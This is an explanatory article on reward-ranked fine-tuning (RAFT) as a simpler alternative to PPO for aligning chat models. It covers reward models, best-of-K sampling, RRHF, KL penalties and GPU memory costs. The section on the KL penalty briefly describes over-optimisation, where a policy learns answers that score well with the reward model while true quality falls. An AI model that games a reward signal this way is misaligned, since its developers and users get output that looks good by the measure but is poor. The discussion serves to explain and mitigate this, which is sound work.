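# Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) as a simpler alternative to PPO for aligning chat models

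## Background: training a chat model against a reward model

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. The model generates several answers to each prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the language model on the highest-scoring answers before repeating the cycle. Dong, Xiong and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology proposed the method in *RAFT* (April 2023) as a simpler substitute for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers of chat models typically used at the time.

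Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) is also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning or iterative best-of-n fine-tuning. Two unrelated methods share the acronym. In *RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) use it for Retrieval Augmented Fine Tuning, which trains a model to answer questions from a set of documents while ignoring the irrelevant ones. *RAFT* (2026) is about fine-tuning a model for specialist domains without losing its general ability.

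### Demonstrations and comparisons

RAFT replaces only the last stage of the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pipeline. Dong and colleagues followed the version of this pipeline described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used it to train InstructGPT from the language model GPT-3.

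Their pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to raise the probability of those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The language model can be thought of as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt.

Written answers are expensive, though, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the next stage collects comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.

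They used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Developers typically build one by taking a language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number.

### From scores to preferences

Nobody tells the reward model what score an answer deserves. The training data contain only choices, and the link between choices and scores is an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ for the other answer and $r$ for the score. The model assumes that

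$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose one answer scores 2.5 and the other 1.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

Training minimises the average of

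$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the pairs. If the reward model puts the preferred answer one point ahead, the loss on that pair is about 0.31. If it puts the preferred answer one point behind, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order.

The formula depends only on the difference between scores. Liu and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every score therefore changes nothing, so a score on its own has no meaning. Since labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would also leave the loss unchanged. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore need not mean that the first answer is better. Dong and colleagues give this as a reason for ranking answers within each prompt.

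In the InstructGPT work, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward models did roughly as well as one could expect. They were still wrong on more than a quarter of pairs, and a chat model trained against a reward model inherits its errors.

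### The HH-RLHF dataset

OpenAI's comparisons came largely from prompts that its own customers had submitted. Most of the early RAFT experiments on chat instead used HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the work that produced it.

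Each item contains a prompt, usually the conversation so far, and two model-generated answers, one of which a crowdworker marked as better. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, explains that the company collected the helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. For the harmlessness data, workers had to "red team" the model by writing prompts likely to draw out a harmful answer. The copy that Dong and colleagues used has 112,000 training pairs and 12,500 test pairs.

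The data are rougher than those numbers suggest. *Reward Modeling*, a page in the documentation of LMFlow, the open toolkit that includes RAFT's code, shows a sample pair. A person who has been asking about the noises dinosaurs made tells the assistant that it cannot read. The preferred reply is "You can read?" and the rejected one is a remark about how much humans don't know. Neither is a good answer. A comparison only records which of two replies a worker liked more, so the preferred one may still be poor. This matters for any method that treats the "chosen" answers as examples to copy.

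### What PPO does

Once the reward model is trained, the developer can use it to train the policy to produce responses that score well. The InstructGPT pipeline did this with PPO, a general reinforcement-learning algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, without human labels, because the reward model scored the responses in place of the labellers.

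PPO as developers apply it to chat models involves four networks:

- The policy is the language model in training. It generates the answers.
- The reward model scores each finished answer.
- The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy as it was after SFT, and it shows how far training has moved the policy.
- The critic predicts, part-way through an answer, how much reward the policy can expect by the end. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs from a copy of the reward model.

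In each PPO step, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores each answer. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the algorithm estimates an "advantage", which is roughly how much better the result was than the critic had predicted. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than predicted and lowers the probability of those that led to worse ones. It also uses the same data to correct the critic's predictions. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the same cycle of collecting samples, estimating advantages and updating both policy and critic.

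The word "proximal" refers to a limit on how far the policy moves in one step. PPO computes the ratio $\rho$ between a token's new probability and its probability when the policy generated the answer. With advantage $A$ and a small constant $\epsilon$, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage from 0.10 to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further adds no improvement. This limit helps prevent a few lucky samples from causing a large, damaging update. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a way to approximate a stricter constraint with much less computation.

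The results explain why PPO became the default. Labellers preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full-size GPT-3.

### The KL penalty

Clipping limits each step, but many small steps can still move the policy far from where it started. This is a problem because the reward model is only reliable on answers similar to those it was trained on. With enough optimisation, the policy will produce bad answers that score well. This leads to what is usually called over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

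Ouyang and colleagues countered it with a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy departs from the reference model. Leaving aside one optional term, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To see the size of the effect, suppose training has made some answer 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the answer loses 0.3 points of reward.

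Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which implies that doubling the gain in reward takes about four times the divergence. PPO also made the InstructGPT model worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The optional term in the InstructGPT objective mixes in updates on ordinary pretraining text, which greatly reduced this decline.

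### Best-of-K

Best-of-K sampling (many papers write n for K) is a much simpler way to use a reward model, and it requires no further training. The system samples K answers to a prompt, scores each one, and shows the user the highest-scoring answer.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared best-of-n sampling directly with PPO. Both methods started from an OpenAI model that was trained on human demonstrations to answer questions by searching the web. When a reward model chose the best of 64 answers, people preferred that answer to the starting model's ordinary one 68% of the time. They preferred the PPO-trained model's answers to the starting model's 58% of the time. Combining the two methods brought little improvement over best-of-64 alone.

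Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, and some are particular to their setting, so the result doesn't show that PPO is worse in general. For example, with 64 attempts the system could visit many more websites and then pick the answer that had turned out best. They also note that best-of-K, unlike reinforcement learning, has no hyperparameters to tune, and that their reward model may have been harder for best-of-K to exploit. Still, the result showed that plain selection could compete with reinforcement learning when both used the same reward model.

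The drawback is that every answer a user sees takes K generations and K calls to the reward model. Best-of-64 therefore takes 64 times the generation work for every question, for as long as the system is in use. Nakano and colleagues found that some sampling was a good use of computing power but too much was wasteful. They chose K = 4 for their smallest model, which had 760 million parameters.

The extra computation could be done during training instead. If a developer fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-K answers, a single answer from the new model should look more like the best of K from the old one. Dong and colleagues describe RAFT this way, with the model learning repeatedly from its own best-of-K policy.

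### Where the idea came from

Improving a model by selection or search, then training it to imitate the result, is older than chat models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this expert iteration and applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The "expert" was a slow search through possible moves, and the "apprentice" was a neural network trained to predict the search's choices. After training, the network alone won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. Its predictions could then guide a new search, which won 97% of games against the unaided search.

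In RAFT, best-of-K sampling is the expert and the policy is the apprentice. The analogy is imperfect because a reward model only estimates what people would prefer, whereas the rules of Hex determine who has won. Best-of-K can therefore select responses that people would not prefer, and the chat model can learn to imitate them.

The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding the draws that fail a test. In *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert uses the term for the whole procedure of generating, filtering and fine-tuning, and reserves "best-of-N" for selection without training. He lists Anthropic's assistant and Meta's Llama 2 chat models among the systems that used rejection sampling, and notes that it has no canonical implementation. The terms were used less strictly in older papers.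 In WebGPT, for example, Nakano and colleagues used "rejection sampling" to mean selecting an answer at inference time, and did not train on the selected answers.

In the same month as RAFT, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) at Alibaba and Tsinghua University published *RRHF*, a similar method that also moves best-of-K into training. They trained the model on the best answer in each group and added a ranking loss, which penalises the model whenever it gives a worse answer a higher probability than a better one.

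The RRHF experiments on HH-RLHF offer some early evidence that the imitation works. The starting model, Alpaca, had an average reward of −1.18. Picking the best of four answers raised that to −0.97, and the strongest RRHF model reached −0.96 with a single answer per prompt. The comparison is imperfect because RRHF also trained on the dataset's two answers to each prompt, and the reward model that guided the training also scored the results.

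Each group cites the other's work as contemporaneous and similar, but they disagree on what matters. Yuan and colleagues consider the ranking loss necessary because it lets the model also learn from the worse answers, which RAFT discards. Dong and colleagues emphasize new samples, which the model generates in each round as it improves. RRHF in its standard form collects its answers before training starts, and can take them from other models or from people.

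## How the training loop works

RAFT can only select from answers that the model already gives, so training has to start from a model that sometimes answers well. In the journal version of *RAFT*, which came out later in 2023, Dong and colleagues first put LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with seven billion parameters, through one pass of SFT on HH-RLHF. They then repeated these steps:

1. Draw $b$ prompts at random from the training set.
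2. Sample $K$ answers to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score all $bK$ answers with the reward model.
4. Keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and discard the rest.
5. Run SFT on the $b$ kept answers, starting from the current weights.

The updated policy then answers a new batch of prompts. Dong and colleagues stopped training when the reward had oscillated around a fixed level for three iterations.

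The chat experiments used $b = 2048$ and tested $K = 8$, 16 and 32. With $K = 32$, the model writes 65,536 answers per iteration, each up to 128 tokens long, and trains on 2,048 of them. Each round of SFT runs for two epochs on the kept answers, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, the same as in the initial SFT.

The RAFT paper varies the sampling temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. If two possible next tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.7 changes them to about 88% and 12%. Lower temperatures produce fewer odd answers, but the answers are more alike. If all $K$ answers sampled for a prompt are nearly the same, selecting the one with the highest reward gains little.

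The fine-tuning step uses the ordinary SFT loss. Writing $y_i^*$ for the answer kept for prompt $x_i$, training minimises

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\log \pi_\theta(y_i^*\mid x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The reward itself doesn't appear in this formula. Once the reward model has picked the answers, the rest is the same as training on answers written by people.

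*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares RAFT with STaR, a 2022 method for teaching models to reason. STaR retrains the original pretrained model on the newly collected answers in each round, whereas RAFT continues from the latest model. STaR also generates only one answer per problem, and for hard problems the model is given the correct result and has to generate the reasoning.

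### Local and global ranking

In the first version of the paper, from April 2023, the model wrote one answer to each of $b$ prompts, and the developer pooled the answers and kept the top $1/k$. In an experiment on completing film reviews, Dong and colleagues used 1,280 prompts per iteration and kept the best fifth, or 256 answers. This method is called global ranking because it compares answers to different prompts. The journal version uses local ranking, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

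For example, suppose the model writes four answers to each of two prompts, and we keep two of the eight. In the second row of the table, we add 5 to every score for prompt B.

| | Scores for prompt A | Scores for prompt B | Local ranking keeps | Global ranking keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1.2, 0.4, −0.3, 0.9 | −2.0, −2.6, −1.1, −3.0 | 1.2 from A, −1.1 from B | 1.2 and 0.9, both from A |
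| After adding 5 to B | 1.2, 0.4, −0.3, 0.9 | 3.0, 2.4, 3.9, 2.0 | 1.2 from A, 3.9 from B | 3.9 and 3.0, both from B |

Local ranking keeps the same two answers in both rows, since the answer that scored −1.1 in the first row is the one that scores 3.9 in the second. Global ranking keeps no answers to prompt B in the first row and none to prompt A in the second.

Both rows fit the human comparisons equally well, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the reward model's training loss. With global ranking, this arbitrary constant can determine which prompts the model learns from, so Dong and colleagues changed the algorithm.

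Global ranking made more sense for the experiments in the first version, where the text rewards came from classifiers. One scored how positive a film review sounded, and another scored how neutral (as opposed to toxic) a passage was. A classifier learns from labels on individual texts, so a high score means roughly the same thing whatever the prompt. Global ranking still tends to favour easy prompts, though. A review that opens with praise is likely to continue with praise, so global ranking can select its continuation even if the model did nothing well.

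Dong and colleagues still consider global ranking more sample-efficient when scores are comparable across prompts, because it doesn't have to keep an answer to a prompt on which every attempt was poor. In Lambert's example, which has five prompts with four answers each, keeping the best answer to each prompt gives an average reward of 0.76. Keeping the best five answers overall raises the average to 0.78, but drops one prompt and keeps two answers to another.

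Local ranking has the opposite weakness, because it keeps the best answer to every prompt even when all the answers are bad. In the example, training gives the answer to B that scored −1.1 the same weight as the answer to A that scored 1.2. When a program can check whether answers are right, as in mathematics, developers can avoid this by dropping prompts on which every answer was wrong. Scores from a preference reward model have no natural cutoff for a good answer, because adding a constant to all of them would leave the ranking unchanged.

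Lambert suggests a simple check on whether selection helps. His companion code trains one model on the top-scoring answer to each prompt and another on a random answer from the same group. If the first model is no better than the second, the reward model or the sampled answers aren't providing a useful signal.

### SFT on kept answers as a policy gradient

RAFT looks like supervised learning, but it has a close relationship to reinforcement learning. The aim of reinforcement learning is to raise the average reward of the answers the policy gives. To find out how to change the parameters, policy-gradient methods use the identity

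$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes answer $y$ more likely. The formula says to move in that direction for each answer, by an amount proportional to its reward. With $K$ sampled answers to each of $b$ prompts, the estimate becomes

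$$g=\frac{1}{bK}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\sum_{j=1}^{K}w_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_i),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight on answer $j$ to prompt $i$. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the weight is the reward. Now set $w_{ij}=1$ for the best answer to each prompt and $w_{ij}=0$ for the others. All but $b$ terms vanish, and what remains is the direction that reduces the SFT loss above, multiplied by $1/K$. The constant only changes the step size. At the start of each iteration, when the policy is still the one that wrote the answers, a RAFT update is therefore a policy-gradient update with weights of 1 and 0.

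Most reinforcement-learning methods for language models weight each answer by its reward minus a baseline, which may be a critic's prediction or the average reward of the group. With the group average as the baseline, which is 0.55 for prompt A, the four answers would get weights of 0.65, −0.15, −0.85 and 0.35. RAFT instead gives them 1, 0, 0 and 0. It discards the answer that scored 0.9, although this was nearly as good as the best one, and does nothing to make the answer that scored −0.3 less likely.

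RAFT doesn't train on rejected answers, so they affect the model only indirectly. The kept answer had to score higher than they did, and making it more likely must make some other answers less likely, because probabilities add up to one. But the answers that become less likely aren't necessarily the rejected ones. If a good and a bad answer share most of their wording, raising the probability of the good one can also raise the probability of the bad one.

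The weights on training answers also stay the same however well the model already handles a prompt. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SFT as a policy gradient with a baseline of zero, which treats every training answer as equally valuable. It proposes using the model's current success rate on a prompt as the baseline, so that answers to problems the model already solves count for less. In RAFT, a prompt with four almost equally good answers has as much influence as one where a single answer is much better than the rest.

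RAFT trains on an answer only if it scores higher than the other $K-1$ samples for the same prompt. Ignoring ties, an answer that scores higher than a fraction $F$ of the policy's answers to that prompt is selected with probability $F^{K-1}$. On average, the first update of each iteration therefore follows the policy gradient for a reward of $F^{K-1}$, with $F$ held fixed. With $K=8$, an answer that scores higher than 90% of the others is selected about 48% of the time, and a median answer less than 1% of the time. With $K=32$, the 48% drops to about 4%. Larger values of $K$ focus training on the highest-scoring answers, where the reward model's mistakes are also likely to be concentrated.

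### Why the model samples again

The equivalence is exact only for the first update of each iteration. After that, the policy has changed, but the training answers still come from the old policy. With two epochs over 2,048 answers, this mismatch affects most updates in an iteration. RAFT++, a variant Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2025, corrects for it with probability ratios and clipping like PPO's.

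Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain what SFT on filtered data does once the policy has moved. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ be the policy that wrote the answers, and let $R(y)$ be 1 if an answer passes the filter and 0 if it fails. The average reward of the new policy, measured on the old policy's answers, is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\,R(y)\right].$$

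The ratio corrects for the fact that the new policy would give some answers more often and others less often. For any positive number $u$, it is true that $u\ge 1+\log u$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\big[R(y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\text{constant},$$

where the constant doesn't depend on $\theta$. The answers with $R(y)=0$ drop out, so the right-hand side is the average log-probability of the kept answers, multiplied by the fraction that passed the filter. SFT maximises exactly this quantity. Fine-tuning on filtered answers therefore raises a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. The argument is not new: Qin and Springenberg trace it to work on reward-weighted regression from 1997 and 2007. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) builds on the same inequality.

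The bound becomes looser as the new policy moves away from the old one. When the two policies agree, $u=1$ and both sides of the inequality are equal. If an answer has become twice as likely, the true ratio is 2 and the bound gives 1.69. If it has become 20 times as likely, the bound gives about 4. Sampling new answers makes the current policy the new $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ and sets every ratio back to 1.

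*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives another reason to repeat the loop. Without negative examples, SFT pulls the policy towards a reweighted version of the distribution that produced the answers. This makes training stable, because driving the probability of bad answers towards zero can't improve the objective without limit. But it also keeps the policy close to the old one, which limits how much it can improve before it needs new samples.

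Qin and Springenberg's proof assumes a fixed filter, so it doesn't carry over to the whole RAFT procedure. In RAFT, whether an answer passes depends on the other answers in its group, and those get better as the policy improves. An answer that the developer keeps in the first iteration might be rejected in the fifth. Each iteration therefore raises a lower bound on a slightly different objective. The proof doesn't guarantee that the average score from the reward model will rise from one iteration to the next, so Dong and colleagues had to measure that by experiment.

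Qin and Springenberg also propose importance-weighted SFT, which gives each kept answer a changing weight to tighten the bound. They report a score of 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and better results than ordinary SFT on the same data. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) found a smaller benefit when it tested the method on answers chosen by rejection sampling, with an average of 31.86 over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 30.28 for ordinary SFT. That paper promotes a competing method, and neither group's mathematics results are strong evidence about chat. Still, the loose bound doesn't seem to hurt ordinary SFT very much in these tests.

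Repeating the loop also uses samples more efficiently than raising $K$. If the rewards for a prompt have mean $\mu$, and extreme values are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected reward of the best of $K$ answers is at most $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log K}$. Dong and colleagues use this square-root-of-log-$K$ growth to explain why raising $K$ brings diminishing returns. Going from $K=8$ to $K=32$ takes four times as many samples but raises the limit on the gain by only 29%, from $2.04\sigma$ to $2.63\sigma$. Doubling the limit at $K=8$ would take 4,096 answers per prompt. The developer can instead train on the best of eight answers, then sample eight more from the improved model. If the model learned to match its old best-of-8 answers perfectly, and its new answers varied as much as before, two rounds would double the gain with only 16 answers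 per prompt. Real training gains less because imitation is imperfect and the answers become more alike. Xiong and colleagues found in their mathematics experiments that training only on positive examples quickly reduced the variety of answers. As $\sigma$ shrinks, so does the gain from each new round, which is one reason the reward eventually levels off.

### The KL-adjusted reward

The basic loop has no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the first version of the paper, Dong and colleagues relied on a small learning rate and early stopping to limit how far the model drifted, and left a KL penalty for future work. The journal version includes one as an option. Before ranking the answers, the developer replaces each reward with

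$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This is the same adjusted reward that PPO uses in the InstructGPT pipeline, but RAFT uses it only to choose which answer to train on. Take the two best answers to prompt A, which scored 1.2 and 0.9. Suppose the logarithm is 5 for the first answer, meaning the current policy is about 150 times as likely as the reference model to give it, and 1 for the second. With $\beta=0.1$, the adjusted rewards are 0.7 and 0.8. Unless the adjustment raises one of the other two answers above 0.8, RAFT now selects the second answer, and the model trains on an answer closer to what it would originally have said.

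In the first iteration, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the logarithm is zero for every answer and the penalty has no effect. In later iterations, the penalty can only affect the ranking of answers the policy has already produced. If all $K$ answers have drifted equally far from the reference model, the penalty lowers each score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change and the top answer still enters the training set with a weight of 1. The penalty also adds some work to the scoring step because the reference model has to compute a probability for every sampled answer.

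### Training on another model's answers

The answers used in the SFT step do not have to come from the model being trained. The developer could collect them from a stronger model or from people, and use the reward model to select among them in the same way. The developer does not need access to the other model's weights or gradients, so even a model available only through a paid interface would work.

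Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older and weaker model than LLaMA-7B, on its own best answers, and it reached an average reward of 0.210. When LLaMA-7B supplied the answers instead, GPT-Neo reached 0.739. The gap suggests that the version trained on its own samples was limited more by the quality of those samples than by GPT-Neo's ability to learn from them. However, these scores come from a reward model, and evidence that a weaker model can gain from a stronger one doesn't show that a model can reach the same level by improving on its own answers.

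The mathematics changes in this case. *On the Generalization of SFT* points out that training on a fixed answer $y^*$ is equivalent to a policy gradient with an unusual reward:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The reward is zero unless the policy gives exactly the training answer, and then it is one divided by the answer's probability, so less likely answers earn larger rewards. When the policy trains on its own samples, this factor cancels out, because an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 also turns up in only 1 in 1,000 samples. The factor doesn't cancel when another model supplies the answers. Training can then teach the policy something it would almost never have produced, but it can also pull the policy much further from its starting point.

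The first version of the algorithm could already mix the two sources, with the outside generator supplying an answer with probability $\lambda/(\lambda+1)$. Setting $\lambda=1$ would give an even split, but Dong and colleagues set it to zero in their film-review experiments. They also described an offline variant for a fixed dataset of answers. It starts with a random pool of examples, scores further batches from the dataset, and replaces the worst example in the pool whenever it finds a better one. After each batch, the model fine-tunes on the current pool. Because this variant draws no new samples from the policy, it can't find answers better than those in the dataset.

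### The ranking loss in RRHF

To compute the ranking loss in RRHF, Yuan and colleagues first give each answer $y_i$ a score based on how likely the model is to produce it:

$$p_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens. A long answer is almost always less likely than a short one as a whole, so the formula averages over tokens to make them comparable. The total loss is

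$$L=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\,p_i-p_j)\;-\;\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_{*,t}\mid x,y_{*,<t}),$$

where $y_*$ is the answer with the highest reward. The last term is the same SFT loss as in RAFT, except that Yuan and colleagues sum over tokens for each answer without averaging over a batch. The first term is the ranking loss, summed over every pair of answers.

For example, suppose the model gives the answer to prompt A that scored 0.9 an average log-probability of −1.0 per token, and the answer that scored 0.4 an average of −0.8. The worse answer is ahead by 0.2, so the pair adds 0.2 to the loss, and training raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one. Once the order is right, the pair adds nothing. The model therefore learns from a bad answer, but only while it ranks that answer above a better one. As with local ranking in RAFT, the size of the gap between the two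 rewards doesn't matter.

In their main experiments, Yuan and colleagues gave the model six answers per prompt, four from the starting model and two from the HH-RLHF dataset. They trained a separate chat model, Wombat, on a mix of answers from ChatGPT, InstructGPT, LLaMA and Alpaca. A ranking loss suits such a mix because it can use a weak model's answers as examples of what to avoid. RAFT would discard those answers whenever a stronger model had answered the same prompt better.

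Collecting the answers in advance also separates sampling from training, and each stage took four to six hours on eight A100 GPUs. When Yuan and colleagues instead had the model generate new answers during training, as RAFT does between its rounds of SFT, training took about 30 hours.

They also tried a middle course, in which the trained model generated new answers and went through RRHF again. Human judges preferred the second-round model's answer to the first-round model's in 10% of comparisons and called the other 90% ties. So new samples sometimes improved RRHF's answers as well.

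## Memory and running time compared with PPO

RAFT samples and trains in separate stages, so only one model needs to be in GPU memory at a time. The developer can load the current policy, generate a batch of answers and save them to disk, then swap in the reward model to score them, and finally reload the policy for SFT on the best ones. Little data passes between these stages. With $K=32$, one iteration of the chat experiments produces at most 8.4 million tokens, or a few tens of megabytes of text. The optional KL penalty requires a reference model, which can also run by itself.

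Dong and colleagues present memory use as a practical advantage of RAFT, which they say needs one model in memory at a time, while PPO needs four. PPO could also avoid loading all four together by generating and scoring a batch, saving the results, and then updating the policy and the critic one after the other. But PPO in these experiments generated 2,048 answers between updates, while RAFT with $K=32$ generated 65,536, so PPO would have had to swap models 32 times as often for the same number of answers. The PPO code that Dong and colleagues used kept the language model and the reward model loaded instead.

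### The memory arithmetic

At 16-bit precision, each parameter takes 2 bytes, so the weights of a policy with 7 billion parameters take 14 GB. That is enough to load the model for generating answers, but training takes about eight times as much. *Estimating vRAM*, a guide to GPU memory, counts training with Adam, the usual optimiser, as four copies of the model: one for the weights, one for the gradients, and two for the running averages Adam keeps of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. At 32-bit precision, each copy takes 4 bytes per parameter, so the total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB.

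Estimates vary with what they include. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* gives 70 GB for the same size of model because it counts 2 bytes per parameter for the weights and 8 for the optimiser, but leaves out the gradients. TRL is Hugging Face's open library for training language models with reinforcement learning, and Dong and colleagues used its version of PPO as their baseline.

The table below assumes a 7B policy and a 3B reward model, with 16 bytes per parameter for models in training and 2 bytes for frozen ones. It leaves out activations, the intermediate results a model stores during a pass, which can take many more gigabytes and grow with text length. Figures are in GB, summed over all GPUs.

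| Set-up | Policy | Critic | Reference model | Reward model | Most in memory at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, separate 7B critic | 112 | 112 | 14 | 6 | 244 |
| PPO, critic as one small layer on the policy | 112 | under 0.1 | 14 | 6 | 132 |
| PPO with LoRA, small critic layer, separate reference | 14 | under 0.1 | 14 | 6 | 34 |
| PPO with LoRA, small critic layer, shared reference | 14 | under 0.1 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
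| RAFT, full fine-tuning | 112 | none | 14 if used | 6 | 112 |
| RAFT with LoRA | 14 | none | 14 if used | 6 | 14 |

With a full critic, PPO needs more than twice as much memory as RAFT. A smaller critic narrows the gap. A critic initialized from the 3B reward model, as in the InstructGPT recipe, takes 48 GB and lowers PPO's total to 180 GB.

LoRA has a much larger effect on memory use. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices beside them. A typical weight matrix in LLaMA-7B is 4,096 by 4,096, with about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, the setting Dong and colleagues used for PPO, LoRA instead trains two thin matrices with 131,072 entries in total. Adding a pair like this to two weight matrices in each of the model's 32 layers gives about 8.4 million trainable parameters, whose gradients and optimiser data fit in a fraction of a gigabyte. RAFT can use LoRA too. In the film-review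 experiment from the first version of the paper, it did about as well with LoRA as with full training.

A larger reward model does not raise RAFT's peak memory under full fine-tuning. A 13B reward model takes 26 GB, well below the 112 GB that the SFT stage needs. In PPO, where the reward model stays loaded, the larger model would add 20 GB to every total in the table.

### Out-of-memory errors in 2023

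Dong and colleagues ran their chat experiments on eight A40 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. To fit PPO on this hardware, they had to train it with LoRA. PPO ran out of memory with their 13B-parameter reward model, so they used their 3B model for the comparison. They noted that RAFT could run with the 13B model on the same GPUs. Being able to use the larger model matters for quality, because it picked the preferred answer in 81.7% of held-out human comparisons, compared with 75.8% for the 3B model.

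An LMFlow developer described a similar limit on eight 40 GB A100s in a June 2023 Hugging Face tutorial, *RLHF 实践中的框架使用与一些坑 (TRL, LMFlow)* (roughly, "Using frameworks for RLHF, and some pitfalls"). A 7B policy and a 7B reward model did not fit in memory together in TRL, and another user reported the same problem with the trlx library. The developer switched to a 2.7B reward model, which was right on 69.2% of the test comparisons, against 79.5% for the 7B one. PPO still ran out of memory during the second epoch because some prompts were long. The developer then removed prompts longer than 256 tokens, which cut the training set from 112,000 prompts to 82,147.

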